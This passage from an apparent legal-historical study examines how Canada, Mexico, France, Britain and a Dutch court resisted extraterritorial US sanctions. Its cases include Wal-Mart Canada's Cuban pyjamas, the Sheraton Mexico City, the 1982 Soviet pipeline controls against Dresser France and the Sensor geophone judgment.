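
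The act has little effect until the attorney general issues an order under it. Section 5 allows the attorney general, with the foreign minister's agreement, to order people in Canada to report a foreign measure or to forbid them to comply with it. The attorney general must first conclude that the measure has harmed or is likely to harm significant Canadian trading interests, or that it infringes Canadian sovereignty.

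Attorney General Kim Campbell signed the Government of Canada's *Foreign Extraterritorial Measures (United States) Order, 1992* on October 9, four days after Congress passed the bill containing the new ban. It replaced an order of 1990 and is still in force, as amended in 1996. It imposes two duties:

- **Reporting.** A Canadian company and its directors and officers must tell the attorney general at once of any instruction or hint about the American rules that they receive from someone able to influence the company's policies. They must name the sender and supply the full text.
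- **Non-compliance.** The company, its directors and officers, and its managers and employees in positions of authority may not obey the American measure, or an instruction based on it, in any trade between Canada and Cuba.

The reporting duty targets the quiet instructions from head office that had kept the earlier cases hidden. A company with commercial motives still breaks the order if obeying Washington was one of its reasons, because the order applies "whether or not" compliance was the only purpose of what the company did. A prosecutor would still have to prove that reason, which is difficult if the parent has given no recent instruction because its subsidiary already knows what the parent wants.

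In January 1996 the government extended the order to cover services and technology, as well as measures taken by any level of American government. According to the Department of Foreign Affairs and International Trade's *Canada Amends Order Blocking U.S. Trade Restrictions* (1996), the amended order also required American subsidiaries to deal normally with Canadian companies that Washington had blacklisted for their business in Cuba.

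The maximum penalties depend on the procedure that the prosecutor chooses:

| Procedure | Company | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Indictment, for serious cases | Fine of C$1.5 million | Fine of C$150,000, five years in prison, or both |
| Summary conviction | Fine of C$150,000 | Fine of C$15,000, two years in prison, or both |

Two conditions slow prosecutions under the act. The attorney general must consent, which lets the government hold prosecution in reserve. The authorities must also have served the order on the accused, normally by handing it to an executive of the company. If an order covers a whole class of people, a court may approve another method of service.

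The act also bars Canadian courts from enforcing judgments under the Helms-Burton Act, an American statute of 1996 on Cuba. If the attorney general agrees, a Canadian company that has paid such a judgment can sue the winner in Canada to recover the money. The court may order the sale of the winner's property, including shares in Canadian companies. The Canadian act is not limited to Cuba. *Tariffs Responses Memo* (2025), by the Canadian trade union Unifor, proposed using it against American measures that instructed companies to move production out of Canada.

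### Wal-Mart Canada, 1997

The order faced a public test in March 1997, a few months after Parliament revised the act's penalties. Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary was selling pyjamas made in Cuba. Clark writes that American authorities demanded that it stop selling them, and that the company took the pyjamas off its shelves. Canadian authorities insisted that it keep selling them or risk the C$1.5 million fine. Within two weeks the company announced that it was putting them back.

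*Instilling Some Order into the Confusion of U.S. Unilateral Economic Sanctions* (1997) cites two press reports from the dispute. The Canadian trade minister, Art Eggleton, had warned Wal-Mart by March 6, and by March 14 a headline reported American anger over the pyjamas. A US spokesman said officials were considering whether to act against the company.

The subsidiary gave way twice, first to Washington and then to Canada. Clark inferred that it came to see the Canadian penalty as the greater risk. That is plausible, but the circumstances also made the statute easier to apply. The company had withdrawn goods already on sale in its shops, so everyone could see what it had done and when. A minister could then demand that it reverse a specific act, which would cost a large retailer little. If Wal-Mart Canada had never ordered Cuban clothing, officials would have had far more trouble showing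 that it was obeying American law.

### The Sheraton in Mexico City, 2006

Mexico had a similar law but used it after an American-owned hotel had already expelled its Cuban guests. In February 2006 Cuban officials met American oil executives at the Sheraton Maria Isabel in Mexico City, which belonged to the New York State company Starwood. The US Treasury warned Starwood that the hotel was breaking the embargo, and on February 3 the manager told all 16 Cubans to leave. The hotel sent their room deposits to the Treasury, and the meeting moved to a hotel without an American owner, according to CorpWatch's *Mexico and Cuba Protest Hotel's Expulsion of Havana Delegation* (2006).

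The Christian Science Monitor's *Mexican hotel 'reopens' after US-Cuban spat* (2006) reports that Mexico's foreign minister, Luis Ernesto Derbez, initially said the government would not intervene. After press criticism, he said that the hotel could not enforce American law in Mexico and might face penalties. The hotel's borough, run by an opposition party, then ordered it to close for 16 building code violations, such as the lack of menus in Braille. Business groups and the tourism minister protested that the closure would eliminate jobs and frighten investors, and the city reversed it the next day.

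On March 24 the federal government announced a fine of 1,216,750 pesos (about $111,000) against the hotel company, equal to 25,000 days' minimum wage in the capital. Zagaris (2006), in *Mexico Punishes U.S. Hotel for Expelling Cuban Officials*, writes that the fine was based on Mexico's law protecting trade and investment from foreign laws that violate international law.

In this case the parent company and the hotel complied with the US order at once, and Mexico could only punish them afterwards. The State Department maintained that American law applied to subsidiaries wherever they were. Two members of Congress, Berman and Flake (2006), protested to the Treasury in *Reps. Berman, Flake Ask for Explanation of OFAC Role in Disrupting Meeting* that it was overreaching. Grillo (2006) reported in *Mexican Government Fines Sheraton Hotel* that a business association asked the department to stop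 putting companies in this position, and the department replied that it planned no change in enforcement.

The Christian Science Monitor put the possible American penalty at up to half a million dollars, more than four times the Mexican fine. Starwood also had to decide within hours, with the Treasury on the telephone and no word yet from the Mexican government. Wal-Mart's Canadian managers could still put the pyjamas back on sale after the minister's warning, but Mexico acted only after the Cubans had finished their meeting in another hotel.

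## The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982: France and Britain order deliveries

In 1982 the French government ordered the French subsidiary of a Texas company to ship compressors for a Soviet gas pipeline despite an American ban, and the first three left port that August. Britain forbade four companies to obey the ban. The United States responded by cutting several European manufacturers off from American goods and technology, but it lifted the ban in November.

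### The pipeline and the controls of December 1981

The pipeline was to bring natural gas from Siberia to Western Europe. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* called it the largest East-West trade project to date. Its planned capacity was 35 billion cubic meters a year, and it could deliver nearly 30 billion to West Germany, France, Italy, Austria and other countries for 25 years. West German and French utilities signed contracts for the gas in late 1981. European manufacturers would supply much of the equipment. *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S* (1982), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, put the French share of the Soviet contracts at $700 million.

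Gas loses pressure as it travels, so a long pipeline needs compressors along its route and turbines to drive them. The plans relied on a 25-megawatt turbine designed by the American company General Electric. According to *Soviets Said to Dash West's Hope for Massive Deal*, a press article in the CIA's archive, the largest Soviet turbines then in operation had half that capacity. The article named four European companies that made turbine blades under license from General Electric and were therefore affected by the American sanctions: AEG of West Germany, Nuovo Pignone of Italy, John Brown of Britain and Alsthom-Atlantique of France.

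On December 13, 1981, Poland's communist government imposed martial law to suppress Solidarity, the independent trade union. President Reagan held the Soviet Union largely responsible and tightened controls on exports to the country on December 30. The Commerce Department had controlled equipment for finding and producing oil and gas since 1978, and it now added equipment for transporting and refining them. American exporters needed a license for each sale to the Soviet Union, and the department was not issuing any, so the rule amounted to an embargo. To sell to buyers in other countries, exporters needed a written assurance that the goods would not go on to the Soviet Union.

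The December controls applied to American goods and technology wherever they were. As Cogswell explains, a British or Italian company could no longer sell the Soviet Union a turbine containing General Electric rotors and blades. But the controls did not apply to equipment that a European company made itself, even if Americans owned the company or had licensed the design to it years before.

### The extension of June 1982

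Western leaders discussed trade with the Soviet bloc at a summit in Versailles in June 1982 and signed a joint declaration, which the Reagan administration presented as a common policy. President Mitterrand of France then denied that the declaration would affect French credit to the Soviet Union. Cogswell thought this disagreement was at least part of the reason Reagan extended the controls on June 18.

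The extension covered foreign subsidiaries that Americans owned or controlled, as well as independent foreign companies that used American designs under license or paid royalties to Americans. The difference between the two groups matters for judging the American claim. The new rules took effect on June 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline Info Pack* (1982).

The rules also covered existing contracts, so a manufacturer that had begun building a turbine had to stop work and would owe damages to the Soviet buyer.

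The Export Administration Act required the President, before imposing controls for foreign policy reasons, to consider how other countries would react and whether the United States could enforce the controls. It also required him to take all feasible steps to win other governments' support. Appleton cites a *New York Times* report from the day after the announcement in which some of the administration's legal experts warned that foreign governments could block the rules and shield their companies. Foreign governments did so within two months.

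The administration gave more than one reason for the embargo. Officially, it was a response to events in Poland. But the American ambassador in Paris, Evan Galbraith, said in July that the United States had no interest in helping the Soviet Union produce more gas, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *France defies US embargo on Soviet pipeline* (1982). American officials also feared that gas sales would earn Moscow hard currency and give it leverage over Western Europe. *Resisting Pipeline Pressures*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that supported the sanctions, argued that linking them to Poland was a mistake because the real issue was the security of the Western alliance.

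Because Reagan had tied the controls to Poland rather than to American security, both sides in the later lawsuit treated them as foreign policy controls. Dresser's lawyers could therefore argue that Washington's jurisdiction was at its narrowest.

The Heritage Foundation had a better argument about contracts. Europeans complained that the embargo made companies break their promises to Moscow, and the foundation replied that these companies had earlier contracts with American firms. That reply has some force if a licensee had promised to follow American export rules, including future ones, but much less if the license contained no such promise. Dresser's lawyers said that the United States had never before tried to control products foreigners made with technology that had left America before the controls existed, unless the recipient had agreed to obey later rules.

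### France requisitions the compressors

Dresser France made compressors and pumps, mainly for the oil and gas industry, and had its office and factory in France. Dresser Industries of Dallas wholly owned a Liechtenstein company that held almost all of Dresser France's shares. Dresser France had licensed its compressor technology from Dresser Industries in 1976. It had agreed to sell 21 compressors to Creusot-Loire, a French company that was one of the pipeline's main contractors, and the Soviet purchasing agency Machinoimport.

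With this ownership, the method used in the Fruehauf affair was hardly available, because there was no substantial group of French shareholders to ask a court to appoint an administrator. If France wanted the compressors delivered, the government itself would have to act.

In July the French prime minister's office announced that France could not accept unilateral American actions. In August the government requisitioned the compressors, which obliged Dresser France to complete and ship them. Two pieces of defence legislation, a 1938 law on organizing the nation for war and an ordinance of January 6, 1959, gave the government its general power to requisition goods and services. The industry minister, Jean-Pierre Chevènement, took legal responsibility for the company's actions.

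Representatives of France's two main opposition groups said that the government's order might be illegal and would harm relations with the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* (1982). An export contract is an unusual reason to use a power designed for national defence. But Dresser France's managers could not safely ignore the order while politicians argued about it, because they and their staff risked penalties.

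Three finished compressors were waiting at Le Havre. The company delayed the shipment for three days while diplomats tried to prevent a confrontation. On August 26 the freighter *Borodine* left with the compressors for Riga, then a Soviet port.

### The denial order

Two hours after the ship sailed, the Commerce Department asked its hearing commissioner for a temporary denial order against Dresser France, and he granted it the same day. The order canceled every American export license the company held, whether or not the goods or data were related to the pipeline.

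The Commerce Department obtained the same penalty against Creusot-Loire, which surprised observers because the company was French-owned. Lionel Olmer, the department's under-secretary, said the company had "aided, encouraged and abetted" the shipment. He did not rule out fines or criminal cases. Chevènement warned that reprisals could lead to a trade war, which he said France could only win.

Twelve days later the department narrowed the order against Dresser France to goods and technology for finding, producing, transporting and refining oil and gas. The company regained access to American supplies for its other work, but this was a limited concession because its main business was oil and gas equipment.

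The ban on technical data also affected access to computers. Noam writes in *Electronic Publishing and Information Flows* that the US government ordered Dresser to restrict French engineers' access to design data in the company's computer. He mentions this in one sentence, without a date or details, so it is thin evidence of how the restriction worked or how much harm it did, but it fits the terms of the denial order. A requisition could not have solved this problem, because the French government could take charge of compressors in Le Havre but had no power over a computer in the United States.

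### The lawsuit in Washington

Dresser Industries and its French subsidiary had gone to court before the ship sailed. According to Judge Joyce Hens Green's order, they sued the commerce secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, and other officials on August 23 to prevent sanctions against Dresser France. On August 25 another judge, Thomas Flannery, allowed the government to impose penalties. The court later refused both a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, with the last refusal on November 4.

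The companies argued that Congress had never clearly authorized such controls over foreign subsidiaries for foreign policy purposes, and that international law gave the United States no authority over French economic affairs. A treaty between the United States and France supported them. *Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge* (1983), a note published by the American Society of International Law, quotes the treaty's provision that each country would treat companies formed under the other's laws as companies of that other country.

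The Supreme Court had also just decided a case that helped Dresser. In *Sumitomo Shoji America v. Avagliano* (1982), it held that a New York subsidiary wholly owned by a Japanese company was an American company because it was incorporated in New York, and so had to obey American employment law. Although the case interpreted a treaty and did not settle the reach of export controls, its reasoning suggested that a subsidiary incorporated in France was French even if an American company owned it.

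The US government asked the court to look at "substance over mere formality", arguing that Dresser France was subject to American jurisdiction because people in the United States controlled it. It also argued that American-owned technology remained under American jurisdiction in a French factory, because a license lets someone use a design without transferring ownership. It said private companies could not limit the government's powers through existing contracts with each other. Finally, it argued that if the Act conflicted with international law, an American court had to apply the Act.

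Appleton found the government's reading of the Act persuasive but doubted its view of corporate nationality. He thought neither side had much legal authority to cite about existing contracts. He saw some merit in the government's case on the technology but warned that retroactive controls made the United States look like an unreliable trading partner.

The judges never had to choose between these arguments. A court that considers an injunction before a full trial asks four questions:

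- whether the party that wants it has made a strong showing that it will probably win the case;
- whether that party will otherwise suffer harm that nobody can repair;
- whether an injunction would substantially harm others;
- where the public interest lies.

The court decided that Dresser did not meet this test and left the question of jurisdiction for later. It also rejected Dresser's complaint that the department had imposed the penalty without a fair hearing, because officials had indicated that they would hold one once the parties had exchanged evidence. Dresser lost every ruling, though the court had not rejected its central argument, on jurisdiction. This was of little practical use to the company, since the penalty stayed in force throughout.

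### Whether Dresser invited the French order

Dresser also pleaded foreign sovereign compulsion, a defense that looked strong because France had ordered the shipment and could punish employees who disobeyed.

The US government replied that Dresser France had not sought relief from the requisition and had even invited it. The first charge was plausible, because in August Dresser France and its parent asked an American court to stop the American penalties, whereas the parent in the Fruehauf affair had appealed against the French decision.

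One would also expect this lawsuit from a company that was really trapped. The company had little reason to expect Mitterrand's government to cancel a decision it had publicly defended, and the shipment was only days away, so its failure to fight the requisition in France does not prove that it wanted the requisition. Evidence that the company talked with French officials before the order would be much stronger, but no court ever ruled on whether such conversations took place.

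The government's brief also cited damaging testimony from the president of the Dresser Compressor Group, the division that included Dresser France. He testified that he had the authority to order the subsidiary to obey or disobey the requisition. The government said he chose to disregard the American controls. It used his testimony to argue that Dresser's Dallas headquarters controlled the subsidiary and that the United States therefore had jurisdiction.

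The manager could have told the French staff to keep the compressors in the warehouse, but he could not have protected them from prosecution for doing so. The testimony is therefore better evidence that Americans controlled Dresser France than that the company was legally free to withhold the compressors.

A company in this position cannot safely ask the host state for protection, but if it stays silent, the host state may not act in time. In an American court, the company would be safest if it could show that it told both governments about the conflict, asked the host state to withhold the order or grant an exemption, and obeyed the order only after officials refused. This advice is inferred from the government's brief, since the court did not say what would have satisfied it.

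### Britain's directions

Britain already had a suitable statute, the Protection of Trading Interests Act, which Parliament passed in 1980 after American antitrust cases over an alleged international uranium cartel. According to the American Society of International Law's note, the Act lets the government stop people in Britain from handing over evidence that American authorities demand. The Act also limits the enforcement of foreign antitrust judgments in Britain. If an American court awards more than the actual damages, as American antitrust law allows, a British company that has paid can sue to recover the excess.

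The first section of the Act is broader and applies when a foreign government regulates international trade in a way that affects people doing business in Britain and damages or threatens British trading interests. The responsible minister first makes an order identifying the foreign measure. People in Britain may then have to report demands that they comply with it, and the minister can issue directions forbidding them to comply. Anyone who knowingly disobeys commits an offence and can be fined. The Canadian act of 1984 followed much the same plan.

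The trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, named the American controls in an order at the end of June 1982. On August 2 he issued directions to four companies with pipeline contracts: the British company John Brown Engineering and three American subsidiaries, Smith International (North Sea), Baker Oil Tools (UK) and AAF.

The British directions were less intrusive than the French requisition. They forbade the companies to hold back goods because of the American rules, but they did not take over the contracts or order a particular cargo to sail. In principle, a company that missed a delivery because of a strike or a shortage of parts did not breach the directions. A direction still gave good protection to a company that wanted to deliver, because its managers could show their American parent that British law left them no choice.

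The record contains little about how the three American subsidiaries used that protection. Of the four companies that received directions, only John Brown is on Appleton's list of those Washington penalized. The others may have made no deliveries before November, or Washington may have chosen not to act against them.

*Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S* reported that West Germany and Italy had also ordered their companies to proceed, but Cogswell names only Britain and France as giving orders. Whether a government had given an order would matter to a company that pleaded compulsion in an American court. Nuovo Pignone differed because the Italian state owned it and could decide as a shareholder whether to proceed.

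### European companies without American parents

The denial orders of September and October went to companies that no American owned. Appleton gives the dates and the shipments that led to them:

| Company | Date of order | Shipment | American connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresser France | August 26 | Three compressors | Subsidiary; licensed design |
| Creusot-Loire, France | August 26 | The same compressors | Bought American-designed equipment |
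| Nuovo Pignone, Italy | September 4 | Two turbines | General Electric rotors |
| John Brown, Scotland | September 9 | Six turbines | General Electric rotors |
| AEG-Kanis, West Germany | October 5 | Two turbines | Rotors made under General Electric license |
| Mannesmann, West Germany | October 5 | The same two turbines | Exported American-designed equipment |

Washington had a weaker legal claim over the five companies other than Dresser France, because it could not say that Americans controlled them. But its practical power over them was much the same, since American suppliers had to obey its orders whoever controlled the company they supplied.

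The effect on production depended on the parts each company already had. John Brown could ship six turbines because it had rotors for them. Once those rotors were used, the British government could not obtain more by ordering John Brown to deliver, and the December controls already stopped General Electric from sending any. A licensed European manufacturer could make rotors without American help, which explains why Washington had tried to bring licensees under the ban.

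The damage from the orders is harder to estimate. Dresser France spent nearly two weeks without access to American goods or data and then lacked supplies for its main business until mid-November. The controls ended ten weeks after the order against Nuovo Pignone, nine weeks after the one against John Brown and less than six weeks after the ones against the two German companies. None of the six companies had given up the Soviet deliveries that the penalties were meant to stop. A company with a few months of parts in stock could survive a cut-off that long, but one that needed American components every week might not have. European diplomats in Paris thought at the time that tough reprisals by Washington could do serious short-term damage.

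American companies also lost business. In the mid-1970s the United States was the leading foreign supplier of oil and gas machinery to the Soviet Union. By 1983 its share of that market was below 0.4 percent, while West German, Italian, French, British and Japanese companies together had over 70 percent. Earlier export controls and colder relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan caused part of the decline, but the pipeline embargo gave Soviet buyers another reason to avoid equipment that depended on American parts.

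### Why Reagan lifted the controls

On November 13, 1982, Reagan announced that he was lifting the controls of December and June. He explained that the allies had reached substantial agreement on a plan for economic relations with the Soviet Union. They would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, would tighten controls on strategic goods and would work towards a common policy on export credit. France said the same day that it was not a party to the agreement.

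That denial weakens Reagan's account without disproving it. The allies had been discussing these subjects for months, and the plan gave Washington a result it could point to after the dispute. The embargo may have helped Reagan get a joint policy on future trade, if that was his main aim, but it did not stop the deliveries or the pipeline. Nor did the European governments accept that the United States could regulate companies in their countries.

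Appleton took the second view and called the sanctions an overwhelming failure. He argued that an embargo can work only if it keeps the goods from the target, and that the administration had extended the controls without an adequate way to enforce them. By early October, European companies had shipped at least three compressors and ten turbines. The Soviet Union was also reportedly developing its own new generation of turbines, which would make a lasting embargo less useful.

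The dispute also hurt the Western alliance. In August the diplomats in Paris predicted that Reagan would come to accept that the embargo was hurting NATO more than the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. A later briefing by the Congressional Research Service (1982) describes two schools of thought in Washington. One wanted to stop or delay the pipeline, while the other accepted that Europe would build it and wanted to make Europe less vulnerable to a cut in Soviet gas. The June extension had strengthened the second school, which could now also argue from the rights of existing contract holders and foreign governments. The November plan, which included a study of other energy supplies, was close to what that school wanted.

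Events in Poland are a less convincing explanation. The Polish government had announced the release of Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's leader, a few days before Reagan lifted the controls, but martial law was still in force, so much of the official reason for the controls remained.

The administration gave up the controls while it was winning in Congress and the American courts, which suggests that the shipments and the quarrel with its allies mattered more than the lawsuits. A bill in Congress to overturn the controls had failed in September. On November 1 a senior Commerce Department official upheld the order against Dresser France, and three days later the court refused an injunction for the last time. A Dutch court had ruled that the embargo did not excuse an American-owned company from a contract, but that court had no authority over the US government.

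### Later changes to American export law

The Commerce Department's new rules let companies export pipeline equipment, including compressors and turbines, under a general license, but still controlled new technologies and the machinery used to make the equipment. The change gave companies the trade they wanted but left the dispute over jurisdiction unresolved, much as the China license had in 1969.

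Congress then had to decide whether to renew the Export Administration Act, which expired on September 30, 1983. It passed short extensions while the House and Senate argued over new bills. When the Act lapsed again on March 30, 1984, Reagan kept the controls in force by executive order.

The amendments that Congress finally passed in 1985 dealt with the complaint about existing contracts. The President could no longer ban exports for foreign policy reasons if a company had already contracted to make them, unless he certified to Congress that a breach of the peace seriously and directly threatened American strategic interests. A repeat of the 1982 controls would have had difficulty meeting that standard, since martial law in Poland was hardly a direct threat to the United States.

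Congress protected existing contracts but kept the President's power over persons "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", the phrase Reagan had used to cover foreign subsidiaries. It did not settle whether Dresser France had been subject to American law. In 2018 Congress repealed most of the 1979 Act, including the protection for existing contracts. American ownership alone does not bring a foreign company under the statute that replaced the Act, so officials who wanted to stop a similar shipment today would have to rely mainly on the American technology in the compressors.

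## The Sensor judgment of 1982: a Dutch court enforces a contract against a US ban

While France and Britain used government orders to defeat the American controls, a court in The Hague reached a similar result through ordinary contract law. A French customer had sued a Dutch manufacturer that refused to deliver because its American ownership brought it under the US ban. The Dutch ruling is the only one from the pipeline dispute to decide whether the United States had jurisdiction over a foreign subsidiary, since American judges never decided that question in the Dresser case.

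### An order for geophones

The buyer was Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles (CEP), a French company, and the seller was Sensor Nederland, a Dutch one. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, CEP offered in 1982 to buy 2,400 strings of geophones with spare parts, and Sensor agreed. Geophones detect vibrations in the ground, and survey crews lay them in strings to search for oil and gas. The delivery terms listed the Soviet Union, so Sensor knew where the goods were going. The controls of June 1982 covered exploration equipment as well as pipeline parts.

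After several weeks of discussion, Sensor told CEP that it could not deliver because, as a subsidiary of an American corporation, it had to respect the embargo. Sensor's parent was Geosource, of Houston. *Extraterritoriality of Export Controls* (Rizor, 1989) describes Sensor as wholly owned. CEP asked the District Court in The Hague to make Sensor complete the order.

The Dutch government had an interest in the wider project, since Rizor lists the Netherlands among the countries whose gas companies had agreed to buy the Siberian gas, but it did not order anyone to deliver, requisition the geophones or forbid Sensor to obey the US ban. CEP needed only a contract and a ruling from a local court. A customer can therefore succeed even if the subsidiary has no local shareholders, in which case the method used in the Fruehauf affair would fail.

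On September 17, 1982, the court ruled for CEP, ordering Sensor to deliver and setting a penalty if it failed to. The court's president had heard the case in urgent proceedings, which is why CEP got a ruling within three months of the American ban. An order to deliver was probably more useful to CEP than damages, since CEP presumably had a Soviet customer waiting.

### Whether American law could excuse the breach

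Sensor's defence could succeed only if a Dutch judge had a reason to apply an American embargo. The parties had not chosen a law to govern their contract. The court applied Dutch law because the seller's performance distinguishes a sale from other contracts, and Sensor, the seller, was in the Netherlands.

The American ban could still affect the case. The court looked to a convention on contract law that the European Community had opened for signature in 1980 but that was not yet in force. *The Netherlands* (1983), the English translation of the judgment, includes an editorial reference to the same convention. The convention allowed a judge to give effect to the mandatory rules of another country that had a close connection with the case, even if that country's law did not govern the contract. An embargo is a mandatory rule because the parties cannot agree to ignore it.

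Sensor, a Dutch company, had sold goods to a French company for use in the Soviet Union, and the sale's main connection to the United States was Sensor's American ownership. Sensor could rely on the US ban only if international law gave the United States authority to impose it, so the court had to decide whether it did. The headnote to the published law report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists three possible grounds for that authority: nationality, the protection of the state's own interests, and effects on American territory.

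The United States may regulate Americans abroad, so the court had to decide whether Sensor was American. The *Netherlands Friendship, Commerce, and Navigation Treaty* (1956), in force since December 1957, treats a company formed under the law of one country as a company of that country, so Sensor was Dutch. The US Supreme Court had recently interpreted the similar clause in the US treaty with Japan in much the same way.

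An American lawyer could answer that such clauses were meant to make each country recognize the other's companies, so that they could own property and go to court, and that Washington may still regulate the American controllers of a Dutch company. That is a fair reading of the treaty's purpose, but the United States then needs another ground for its claim, because it can no longer simply say that the subsidiary is American.

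The court accepted that a state may protect itself against conduct abroad that endangers its security or creditworthiness, but it did not accept that this covered the foreign policy aim behind the embargo. President Reagan had made this conclusion easier to reach by basing the June controls on foreign policy rather than national security.

The court could not see how the sale would have direct and unlawful effects inside the United States, since the goods did not come from there and the exporter was not American. This reasoning depends partly on the court's finding that Sensor was not American. Even if Sensor had counted as American, it would be hard to name any direct effect that Soviet crews using Dutch geophones would have in Texas.

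### The European Community's comments and *Barcelona Traction*

Five weeks earlier, on August 12, the European Community (1982) had delivered legal comments to the State and Commerce Departments that reached the same conclusions. Its main authority on the nationality of companies was *Barcelona Traction*, a 1970 decision of the International Court of Justice. Barcelona Traction was a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the company's Belgian shareholders. The International Court dismissed the claim. It held that the injury was to the company, that the company was Canadian because it was incorporated and had its registered office in Canada, and that its shareholders' nationality gave Belgium no right to sue.

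By the same reasoning, a company incorporated and registered in the Netherlands does not become American because its shareholders are. But *Barcelona Traction* was about diplomatic protection, meaning which government may bring a claim for a company that another state has harmed. The Community admitted this but argued that the ruling reflected a general principle. The argument is plausible but not conclusive. There are good reasons to let only one state bring a claim over an injury, since otherwise every government with a shareholder could bring its own, but states often accept that two of them may regulate the same person.

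The International Court also observed that national courts sometimes look behind a company to its owners, for instance to stop the owners from evading legal obligations. That passage is useful to the American side, but the Community did not discuss it in its comments.

The Community made a better argument when it asked how the United States would react if the positions were reversed. It pointed to the American anti-boycott rules and predicted that if a foreign parent sued its American subsidiary for ignoring a foreign export ban, an American judge would hear the case but refuse to enforce the ban, because enforcing it would violate American public policy. Five weeks later, the Dutch court treated the American ban in a similar way.

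The Community also objected that the regulations applied to foreign companies that had promised in licensing agreements to follow American export rules. It held that a government could not extend its jurisdiction by encouraging companies to sign such promises, and that a company's consent could not stop its own state from objecting.

Several of the Community's other arguments relied on American law. American appeals courts had begun to weigh the interests of both countries before applying antitrust law abroad, and the Community wanted the President to do the same before making a rule, since judges might not be able to review it afterwards. It pointed out that earlier embargoes had been milder. The 1979 rules on Iran had largely exempted companies incorporated abroad, and the Soviet grain embargo had let exporters fulfil existing contracts. The Community also complained that the June controls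 offered no compensation, even to subcontractors who used no American technology and might go out of business.

These points show that the controls were unusually harsh, but even a milder embargo with compensation would have raised the question of whether American ownership of a foreign subsidiary gives the United States jurisdiction over it.

### The American case for jurisdiction through ownership

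In *Extraterritoriality, Conflicts of Jurisdiction, and United States Foreign Policy*, a speech he gave as deputy secretary of state, Dam (1983) defended the American position. He said successive administrations and Congresses had held that the link between parent and subsidiary justified American jurisdiction when substantial American interests were involved. *Managing Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Problems* (Small, 1988), by the State Department lawyer responsible for these disputes in the mid-1980s, quotes a House report on a 1977 amendment to the export law. According to the report, the amendment was meant to let the President control foreign subsidiaries' exports even when the goods were not of American origin. This weakens Dresser's argument that Congress had never authorized such controls, though a Dutch judge had no duty to follow Congress.

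The argument from control is that a wholly owned subsidiary does what its parent wants, and the parent is American by any test, including the one in *Barcelona Traction*. If Washington may forbid a Houston company to trade with the Soviet Union, it should also be able to forbid the company to trade through a subsidiary whose managers the company can dismiss. Sensor's behavior supports this argument, since it refused to carry out a sale it had agreed to and gave its American ownership as the reason, even though American officials had no power in The Hague.

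The other argument for applying the ban to foreign subsidiaries is that it prevents evasion. If the ban covered only companies incorporated in the United States, a Texas manufacturer could pass a Soviet order to its Dutch subsidiary and receive the profit as a dividend. The embargo would then fall mainly on American workers and on companies without foreign factories, while multinationals went on trading.

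Both arguments have force, but they justify only narrower controls than those imposed in June. The argument from control justifies orders to the parent about its own conduct. Sweden took roughly this approach in 1985, when it required Swedish companies to use their control over subsidiaries to prevent investment in South Africa. According to Small, the Swedish government added that a state should not force its nationals to act in ways incompatible with the law of the foreign country they are in. Under that principle, Washington could have told Geosource not to approve the sale, but would have had to give way once a Dutch court ordered delivery.

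The risk of evasion justifies action against evasion, but does not by itself justify a ban on all of a subsidiary's business. Rizor proposed a doctrine of evasion that starts from territorial sovereignty and borrows the idea of closing loopholes from tax law. Under it, the United States could presumably act if Geosource moved an order from Houston to The Hague to escape the embargo. It would have a much weaker case against Sensor, because CEP itself had approached Sensor.

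Dam and Small also argued that other governments reached beyond their borders. West Germany claimed authority over a foreign merger that affected its market, and the European Commission was investigating wood-pulp producers for conduct outside the Community. These examples are good evidence against the view that jurisdiction should always stop at the border. They support the pipeline controls less well, because those governments were responding to effects in their own markets. The Swedish law is a closer parallel because, like the pipeline controls, it relied on ownership.

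On balance, the Dutch court was right about Sensor. A state can reasonably use ownership as a basis for directing its own nationals. But if ownership alone gave the parent company's home state full authority over a subsidiary, every country with foreign investment would have to accept other governments' trade policies in its own factories, and the United States does not accept this at home.

### What the judgment left open

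The ruling bound CEP and Sensor, but as a trial court's decision in urgent proceedings it did not bind other Dutch courts or American ones. The issue lost its urgency eight weeks later, when Reagan lifted the controls. It is unclear whether the geophones ever reached the Soviet Union. Sensor does not appear on Appleton's list of the companies Washington cut off from American supplies, so it seems to have escaped the penalty that Dresser France suffered.

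The court treated the geophones as non-American, so it did not have to decide whether the United States may control its own products abroad. Small doubted that any case under the pipeline controls was purely about ownership, because Dresser France, for example, had used its parent's technology. If Sensor's designs came from Houston, the United States had a second basis for its claim, which the judgment did not really test. The Community would have rejected that basis too, because it denied that goods have a nationality. Cogswell notes that it cited decisions from Hong Kong and Antwerp in support.

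A genuine security control would also be a harder case, because the court's reasoning left room for a state to protect its security, and treaties of friendship like the Dutch one usually contain an exception for essential security interests. But such conflicts should be less common. Dam observed that all the allies already prohibited exports that contributed directly to Soviet military strength, so a Dutch seller of those goods would normally have been breaking Dutch law too.

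A seller can also avoid Sensor's position by including a contract term that excuses it from delivering if the United States bans the sale. The judge would then apply the contract without having to recognize any American authority over the company. The customer would have to agree to bear that risk, and a host state could still forbid the seller to use the clause.

The US government became somewhat more cautious after the dispute. Small wrote that it seemed worried enough about these conflicts to accept a narrower scope for new sanctions under the 1977 emergency act. He described the Dutch ruling as part of the criticism that the pipeline controls provoked, and no one can separate its influence from that of the European governments.

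Later court decisions that adopt or reject the Dutch court's reasoning on ownership are hard to find. Dutch judges have since faced the related question of whether the risk of American penalties can excuse a company outside American jurisdiction from performing a contract. *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021), by the Dutch law firm Kneppelhout, discusses a dispute over a contract to inspect pipelines in Iran. Force majeure excuses a party when an event outside its control and responsibility prevents performance. The firm says that being put on the US sanctions list is a major risk for any company with many customers or suppliers in the United States. That risk exists even if the American rule violates international law, so a judge who follows the Sensor ruling on jurisdiction may still have to decide whether the seller or the customer should bear the loss.

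## The EU blocking statute: Cuba in 1996, Iran in 2018

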